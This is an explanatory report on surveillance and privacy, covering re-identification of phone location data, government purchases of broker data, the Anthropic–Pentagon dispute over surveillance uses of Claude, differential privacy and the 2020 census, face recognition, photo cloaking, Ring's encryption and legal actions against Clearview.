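Sellers and agencies have argued that these records are anonymous because they contain a code instead of a name. The best-known evidence against this is a 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues of 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location only to the nearest antenna and the time only to the hour. Four such points, picked at random from a person's record, were enough to single out 95% of the people in the dataset, and two were enough for more than half.

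Four points are usually enough to single out one person because few people share all four. As a rough calculation, suppose one person in 100 was near a given antenna in a given hour. If people moved independently, one in 100 million would match at four different places and times, so a second match among 1.5 million people would be very rare. Real people share offices and commutes, which is partly why four points singled out 95% of people in the study rather than nearly all of them.

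Blurring the records helps little. The study found that uniqueness falls with roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so halving uniqueness would require data about a thousand times coarser.

Singling out a record doesn't reveal whose it is. Someone still has to know where the person was on a few occasions, but that is often easy because a phone is usually at its owner's home overnight. Some companies also sell lists that match advertising identifiers to names and emails. The FTC concluded that Gravy Analytics' data "identifies individual consumers and is not anonymized".

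### Buying what a warrant would otherwise require

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. The court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia had used a warrant to obtain Google's data on phones within 150 metres of it around the time of the crime. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes. The court held that obtaining these records was a search, however short the period they covered, and that people don't give up their privacy merely because a company stores the data. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

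Neither case involved a purchase. Agencies maintain that the warrant requirement applies when they compel a company to hand over data, not when they buy it. In an internal memo that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained, ICE added that bought data differs because it comes with an advertising identifier instead of a phone number. The main statute, from 1986, bars phone and email companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government. It doesn't cover app developers or brokers, so a record that a phone company couldn't sell to the FBI can still reach the agency through a middleman.

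Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that *Chatrie* laid the foundation for closing this gap, since it makes little sense for a constitutional right to depend on whether the government paid for the data. That seems the better reading, but courts may not get to apply it soon. A judge rules on a search when a defendant challenges it, and Locate X's terms have prohibited customers from using its data in legal proceedings. Officers can take a lead from the tool and then rebuild the case from witnesses and public records, so that the defence never learns the tool was used.

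Congress could settle the matter faster, but the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban many of these purchases, passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. Reformers have since tried to attach a ban to the renewal of Section 702, the NSA's foreign surveillance law. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 without a replacement, though collection continues under a one-year court approval from March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that by mid-November Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes two senior Democrats pushing to renew the law before the new Congress sits in January.

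No federal statute or ruling had ended government purchases of location and browsing records from data brokers by early December 2026. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict its own agencies from buying such data.

### What AI adds, and the quarrel over Claude

Analysts could already search location records without language models, and older platforms could join purchased datasets using shared names or phone numbers. Just Security is concerned that language models can add reports and posts that share no identifier with the other data, and let an analyst search the combined data for people with a trait, such as certain political views, instead of for a suspect.

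AI models would also allow far more searches. A person had to type each of CBP's 75 queries a day. A model could summarize the daily life behind every device in a city and flag the unusual ones, though no public document shows an agency doing this with bought records. Most of the public information about the tools is marketing, such as PenLink's description of its Tangles product as AI-powered software that searches social media and the dark web. More searches would also produce more errors. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, warns that such systems mistake satire for threats, and people on a watchlist usually can't find out why they are on it.

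This possibility was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic's model Claude was running on the military's classified systems under a contract that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use", Anthropic refused, and the talks collapsed in early 2026. According to *The New York Times*, as The Spokesman-Review summarised it, Anthropic had agreed that the NSA could use Claude on material collected under foreign intelligence law, but would not accept the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* quotes the newspaper's examples of such data, "geolocation and web browsing data".

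The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that no further restriction was needed because law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. The department called Anthropic's guardrails "ideological whims". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that where such surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI (Axios, *AI's mass surveillance problem*, 2026).

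The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other contractors, and Anthropic sued. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling did not decide anything about surveillance. The Pentagon can still stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

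The Pentagon has a reasonable point that courts and legislatures, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do. But its reassurance depends on what counts as surveillance. Just Security points out that the government doesn't count buying commercial data, so a ban on "mass domestic surveillance" can still allow the purchases. Anthropic's refusal didn't protect many people either, because in May the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, for lawful operational use on its classified networks. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but whether that covers purchased data depends on the same definition.

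### What a phone's owner can do

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone gives the app a row of zeros in place of the advertising identifier. In 2022 the analytics firm Flurry found that only about a quarter of users worldwide agreed. Another firm, AppsFlyer, has reported that nearly half agree, but it counts only people who saw the question in its customers' apps. By either measure, far more people refuse tracking when a phone asks them than when they have to look for a setting. Android users can delete the identifier, but they have to know that it exists.

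Refusing tracking removes the easiest way to link records, but the records may still exist. In 2022 Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change. The apps contained about as much tracking code as before, and a few computed a substitute identifier from the phone's characteristics. Location permission is separate, so someone who refuses tracking may still let a weather app see the phone's location. Denying location access to apps that don't need it probably protects people more than any other setting.

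A virtual private network (VPN) sends a phone's traffic through the VPN company's server, so websites see that server's address instead of the user's. Tor and the relay that Apple sells with its paid iCloud plans also replace the user's address. These tools hide the rough location that an internet address reveals. They can't help when an app reads the phone's exact coordinates and sends them out, because the broker receives the same coordinates whatever route they take. A VPN also moves the user's trust to a new company. In 2024 the antivirus firm Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million after the FTC alleged that it had sold the browsing records of people who used its software, some of which it advertised as a defence against tracking.

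Keeping data on the device works better, because companies can't sell data they don't have or be forced to hand it over. Google used to store the location histories that led police to Chatrie, but has since moved them onto users' phones. Laperruque and Ringrose note that Google now has nothing to hand over in response to a warrant like the one in that case. This protects even people who have never heard of the change, but only from demands made to Google, and the weather app still sells its own copy of their location data.

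### Answering at random

Differential privacy lets organisations learn about groups of people while revealing little about any one person. Its simplest form is randomised response, a survey technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965.

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have taken cocaine. Each person flips a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. If 350 people say "yes", the researcher can estimate how many have taken cocaine.

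- About 500 people answered at random, and about 250 of them said "yes".
- The other 100 "yes" answers came from the roughly 500 who told the truth.
- 100 out of 500 is 20%, so about 20% of the whole group have taken cocaine.

A single answer doesn't prove whether someone has taken cocaine. People who have taken it say "yes" 75% of the time, compared with 25% for people who haven't, so a "yes" is three times as likely from a user. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that Alice was a user should raise that to 43% after hearing her "yes".

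Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues gave the general definition in 2006. A method is differentially private if changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. ε (epsilon) measures how much can leak, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Here the factor is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The estimate becomes more accurate as the group grows. With 1,000 people, the estimate of 20% will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had told the truth. With a million people the error is about 0.1 points, but with 100 it is nearly 10, too large for the estimate to be useful. Repeating the question also weakens the protection. If Alice answers it ten times with fresh coins, the factor grows from 3 to 3^10, or 59,049.

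### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census because of an experiment on its own 2010 tables. Staff reconstructed a record for every resident from the published totals. By matching these records against commercial data from brokers, they confirmed the identities of 52 million people, or 17% of the population. For 2020, the Bureau collected true answers and added noise to the tables it published, which needs much less noise than randomising each answer.

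The Bureau kept each state's total population exact and added noise to the counts for smaller areas, down to single blocks. Alabama sued to stop this in 2021, but the judges refused to block it. Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that the Bureau's trial data tended to undercount racially and politically mixed areas, and that the noise made it difficult to draw voting districts of equal population. The Bureau reduced the noise before the final release.

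Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, disputed the reason for the change. They argued that random guessing would have matched many of the reconstructed records, since most blocks contain, for example, a woman of about 40. The Bureau replied in 2023 with a narrower claim that is harder to dismiss. It said that for 3.4 million people who stood out in their blocks, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, far better than guessing.

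The formal guarantee is also weak. For data on individuals in the main release, the Bureau set ε at 17.14, which gives a factor of about 28 million, compared with 3 for the coin-flipping survey. That is a worst case, and the Bureau divided the allowance among many statistics, so the real leak is probably far smaller. But an ε this large guarantees little by itself. The Bureau chose it because data users wanted accurate counts for small places, and those counts need the most noise.

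### Why noise can't rescue a record that is for sale

Differential privacy hides one person's contribution to a total, but a broker's customer who wants to follow a phone is buying that contribution. If Venntel applied the survey's guarantee, a factor of 3, to a whole day of one phone's movements and split it equally among 60 location points, each reported position would be at most 1.8% more likely to come from the phone's real location than from anywhere else. The record would be almost pure noise, and nobody would pay for it. If Venntel instead gave each point the full factor of 3, the factor for the whole day would be 3^60, a 29-digit number that offers no meaningful protection.

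Some customers could use totals instead of individual records. A shop choosing a site needs to know how many phones pass it, not whose they are. In 2020 Google used differential privacy to publish how much visits to shops, parks and workplaces had changed during the pandemic. A broker could do the same, but it would lose the sales that depend on individual records. Federal law bars the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person. American brokers have no comparable federal duty, and the FTC's orders bind only the individual companies it has pursued.

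## Face recognition, photo cloaking and encrypted home cameras

People can refuse to let an app see their phone's location, but they can't stop a camera in the street from recording their faces. Whoever has the recording can use face recognition software to search for other pictures of the same person, and one of those pictures may have a name attached.

### How software compares faces

Face recognition software finds the face in a photo and straightens it. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, often 512. Developers train the network on millions of labelled photos, adjusting it until two photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people produce dissimilar ones. No single number corresponds to a feature a person would notice, such as the width of the nose.

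Three invented numbers per face are enough to show the comparison.

- Alice's passport photo: 0.9, 0.1, 0.4
- Alice in the street: 0.8, 0.2, 0.4
- A stranger: 0.1, 0.9, 0.3

The distance between two lists is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Alice's two photos are 0.14 apart, while the stranger's photo is 1.14 from her passport photo. If the software treats anything closer than 0.5 as a match, it matches Alice's two photos and rejects the stranger's.

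As in message scanning, a stricter threshold means fewer false matches but more missed ones. NIST runs the main public test and measures both errors. In its July 2024 results, software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a fixed rate of false alarms, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The software has improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, reported that its entry in the August 2026 test, which searched among 12 million people, made over 40% fewer errors in matching border photos with visa photos than its 2025 entry. People in mugshots and visa photos mostly face the camera, so these results overstate how well the software would work on a blurred side view from a shop's ceiling camera.

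False matches also become more likely as the database grows. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in a billion comparisons, a search of 12 million people has about a 1.2% chance of a false match, while a search of a billion people would produce one on average.

Police often use no threshold. NIST (2021) calls this investigation, as opposed to identification. The software returns the closest faces it has, however weak the match, and an officer looks through them. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had nothing to do with, after a search returned his old driving licence photo. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face search alone.

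### Who runs the searches

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photos from websites and social media and sells searches of them to police and government agencies. By June 2024 it had 50 billion images and police had run 2 million searches, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* now gives a figure of more than 70 billion images, an average of eight or nine for every person alive.

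American immigration agencies are important customers of Clearview AI. ICE signed a $9.2 million contract with the company, and the border agency then bought access in February 2026, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). In July, the news site 404 Media published a leaked document that listed face recognition apps among the tools available across ICE, according to Techdirt's *Clearview stories*. Agents use one of these apps, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people in the street and compare them with some 200 million government images. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app had returned two different wrong names for the same woman.

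A wrong match can persist after the search. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* describes a case in which some search results showed a different man and his family, and Homeland Security databases then linked those pictures to the person under investigation.

London's Metropolitan Police compares passers-by with a watchlist of several thousand wanted people. In the year to September 2025 its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and raised about 2,000 alerts, of which the force counted 10 as false. The number of false alerts was low largely because the watchlist is small. Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but NIST found in 2019 that many algorithms produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

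Private individuals can run face searches too, because the website PimEyes sells searches of the open web to anyone who pays. PimEyes says customers should search only for themselves, but it can't reliably tell whether they do.

### Altering photos before posting them

Photo cloaking is the best-known consumer defence against face recognition. Fawkes, a free program that Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2020, makes small changes to a photo's pixels before its owner posts it. The photo looks the same to people, but a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers resembling the list for someone else's face.

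In the example above, a cloaked version of Alice's passport photo might give 0.2, 0.8, 0.3. These numbers are 0.85 away from those of her street photo, too far for a match. A company that learned Alice's face only from cloaked photos would have the wrong numbers for her, and would fail to recognise her in the street even in an unaltered photo.

Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes protected people more than 95% of the time, and 100% of the time in tests on the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii. Protection stayed above 80% even when the recogniser had also obtained some uncloaked photos. LowKey, which Valeriia Cherepanova and colleagues published in 2021, targeted databases like Clearview's, where software compares a new photo with stored ones. They designed its changes against several recognisers at once, hoping the changes would also work on unfamiliar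 ones. LowKey cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1%.

Evani Radiya-Dixit and three colleagues examined Fawkes and LowKey in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, first published in 2021. By then, people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. The researchers found that face recognition software developed after a cloaking tool could identify people in photos that had defeated older software. A company could therefore overcome the cloaks with an ordinary upgrade, without knowing that either tool existed. A company with access to the cloaking tool could also prepare its software for the cloaks or detect which photos people had altered.

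Alice can alter a photo only before she posts it. Once Clearview has copied it, she can't change the cloak on that copy, but Clearview can replace its software every year and run the new version on every image it has stored. If a 2026 model matches Alice's cloaked photo to her street photo, a better cloak released in 2027 won't protect the old copy. Recorded encrypted traffic has the same weakness, but good ciphers have generally resisted attack for decades, while cloaks have lasted a few years at most. Automatic updates can also protect new messages when a cipher has to be replaced, but cloak users get no such benefit.

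This had already begun before the study came out. In early 2021 the Chicago team said that a change to Microsoft's service had made the team's cloaks less effective. The team released a stronger version, but it could protect only new photos.

However good the software gets, cloaking also can't protect the uncloaked photos that most people already have online, or the ones that friends and employers add. Even if a cloak worked on each picture 95% of the time, independently, the chance that it worked on all of 20 pictures would be 0.95^20, or about 36%, and a searcher needs only one match with a name beside it. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, told *The New York Times* in 2020 that billions of unmodified photos were online and that it was almost certainly too late for a tool like Fawkes to work at scale. Ton-That had an interest in saying so, but was probably right.

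Newer cloaks do better in tests. Protego, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong published in 2025, fits a personal mask to the pose and expression in each of a user's photos. It also tries to stop the altered photos from matching one another, a problem earlier tools had neglected. The researchers reported that it was at least twice as effective as existing methods at reducing successful searches, including on recognisers it wasn't designed for. But photos posted in 2025 will also have to fool later recognisers, which the tests could not include.

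Related tools for artists have fared badly. Glaze and Nightshade, from the same Chicago laboratory as Fawkes, alter digital artwork to hinder AI companies that train on it. In 2025 a team from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of their effect. LightShed wasn't tested on faces, but photo cloaking depends on the same kind of one-time alteration.

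The best remaining argument for cloaking is that it might defeat a small company that never upgrades or a stalker who uses old free software. But users could still end up worse off if a false sense of security leads them to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

### Ring's disappearing keys

Home camera footage is easier to protect because it doesn't have to be public. Ring, an Amazon subsidiary, sells doorbells and cameras that store video on its servers. It has long encrypted the video in transit and in storage, but it kept the keys. In 2021 the EFF cited reports that Ring had fired employees for watching customers' recordings. In 2023 Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle an FTC complaint about employees' access to videos and the company's poor security.

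In August 2026 Ring announced a new default encryption scheme, TAKE, which Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes in detail.

1. The camera encrypts its video with a key that changes every five minutes, so a day's footage needs 288 keys. The owner's devices can calculate all of them.
2. Ring can calculate them too, inside an isolated area of an Amazon server called a Nitro Enclave. The enclave releases a key when a feature that the owner has switched on, such as searching video by description, needs it.
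3. Once a key is 24 hours old, the enclave puts the secret behind it through a one-way function and discards the original, as Signal's ratchet does. There are no backups, so Ring can't recreate the key.
4. If the owner plays an older clip, the app sends Ring the necessary key so that it can adjust the video for the connection. Ring deletes the key when it has finished.

Ring has also offered end-to-end encryption since 2021, as an option.

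| | Ring's old default | TAKE | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | Everyone, until TAKE replaces it | Everyone, once the rollout that began in September 2026 is complete | Owners of newer cameras who turn it on |
| Can Ring decrypt the video? | Yes | For 24 hours, and later if the owner's app sends a key | No |
| Video search and AI descriptions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can other people in the household have access as "Shared Users"? | Yes | Yes | No |

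TAKE protects old footage considerably better. Ring stores some customers' recordings for up to 180 days. Under the old default it could read all of them, but under TAKE it can read only about one day's worth without the owner's help. TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new encryption system* reports that police who ask Ring for older video would get subscriber details and encrypted files. Even Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page that urged Americans to switch off their Ring cameras at Halloween, calls the change a big security improvement.

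Amazon overstates the protection TAKE offers when it says that customers keep "full control of your videos". It compares Ring to a locksmith who keeps no copy of the house key, but Ring keeps a copy for a day, which is long enough for its software to analyse every clip. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the EFF in *Cold TAKE*, say that the scheme "might technically add a speed bump" to obtaining full video but falls far short of the privacy people should demand from a doorbell.

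The design supports much of that criticism. The enclave protects the keys, but the software that analyses the video runs outside it, on ordinary servers that receive both the key and the footage. WhatsApp's system runs the AI model inside the protected area, and Ring says it is exploring running its analysis in enclaves too. Amazon also builds the Nitro technology, runs the servers and owns Ring, so customers don't get the separation between operator and chip maker that trusted hardware usually provides. Older cameras can't encrypt video themselves, so their footage gets this protection only when it reaches Ring's servers.

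The end-to-end option avoids these problems, but few people are likely to use it. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* found that it is off by default and that the doorbell cannot store video locally. End-to-end encryption also prevents a couple from sharing a camera through separate accounts, which may put off more people than the loss of AI search. WhatsApp could encrypt by default because its users lost little. Ring chose a weaker protection that it could give to everyone, which will probably do more good for most customers than a stronger one they never switch on.

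### The person in front of the camera

Both kinds of encryption give the keys to the camera's owner, so a courier or neighbour's child whom the camera records has no say in who watches. The owner can post the clip, send it to the police, or upload a frame to a face-search site. Ring has a feature that lets local police request footage from people nearby.

Ring's own software can also identify visitors. Its Familiar Faces feature, which arrived in the United States in December 2025, lets an owner name up to 50 people and get alerts when one appears. To recognise them, it has to scan everyone else in view, which is the basis of the legal objection in EFF's *Ring's Face Scan Plan*. The scanning runs on Amazon's servers, so TAKE permits it. End-to-end encryption prevents it, which gives passers-by a little protection, but only if the owner chose that setting for other reasons.

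Encrypting a face database or the searches of it would not help the people in it, because a police officer with permission to search would still get their names. Only those with power over the camera or the database can protect them, and these have mostly been legislators, regulators and courts.

### Fines, settlements and bans

| Case | Penalty or terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands against Clearview, 2022–24 | €90.5 million in fines, and orders to stop collecting or delete data | No known payment |
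| Britain against Clearview, 2022 | More than £7.5 million, and an order to delete British residents' data | Still in court in October 2026 |
| American Civil Liberties Union against Clearview, Illinois, 2022 | No database sales to most private companies in the US, and none to Illinois police for five years | In force, but the Illinois police ban ends in 2027 |
| Class action against Clearview, 2025 | 23% of the company's value, for people whose photos it had used | Appeals court cancelled it in July 2026 |
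| Class action against Facebook, Illinois, 2021 | $650 million | Paid, at roughly $400 per claimant |
| Texas against Meta, 2024 | $1.4 billion over five years | Meta agreed to pay |

Clearview has no office in the European Union and few assets there to seize. Vlačihová concludes in *60 miliard tváří* that the case is testing Europe's means of enforcing its data protection law, and that they are performing badly. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb tried another approach, filing a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

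In Britain the dispute is still over whether the regulator may fine Clearview at all. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that one tribunal overturned the penalty in 2023 and a higher one largely sided with the regulator in October 2025. Clearview then appealed to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case over three days in October 2026. British data protection law covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone, and also argues that work for foreign governments falls outside the law. Privacy International, which joined the case in support of the regulator, replies that a private contractor can't claim the immunity that states have.

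Clearview seems more worried about a deletion order than about the fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that such an order could end its business. That may be an exaggeration, but a scraped photo rarely shows where its subject lives, so Clearview would struggle to remove British residents' photos without checking or discarding many other people's.

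The American class action produced nothing either. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the lawyers accepted a share of its future value, which would have given the people in the database a stake in its success. The judges who rejected the deal called its benefits "meager" and objected that nobody representing people nationwide had agreed to it, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. They thought its main purpose was to preserve the lawyers' chance of a big payday, according to Bilyk (2026), *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*.

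Facebook was wealthy and had millions of users in Illinois, where a 2008 law lets people sue companies that scan their faces without written consent. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the settlement of a lawsuit under that law, Facebook shut down the system that recognised people in photos and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. The company has since brought back face recognition for narrower purposes, such as catching scam advertisements that use celebrities' pictures.

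Limits on the police have worked unevenly. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, but *The Washington Post* found in 2024 that officers had since asked other forces to run searches for them at least five times. Austria's data protection authority ruled against police who had compared a protest photo with a database of more than 600,000 faces, according to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. The regulator can expect Austrian police to obey, but its ruling came after the search had led to a criminal investigation of an innocent person, and no one could complain until that person learned of the search.

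Some laws have prevented the scanning altogether. Amazon told the EFF that it would not launch Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, all of which restrict private companies' collection of face scans. A courier in Chicago is therefore protected from the feature at every door, whatever settings the owners chose, but loses that protection in Indiana.
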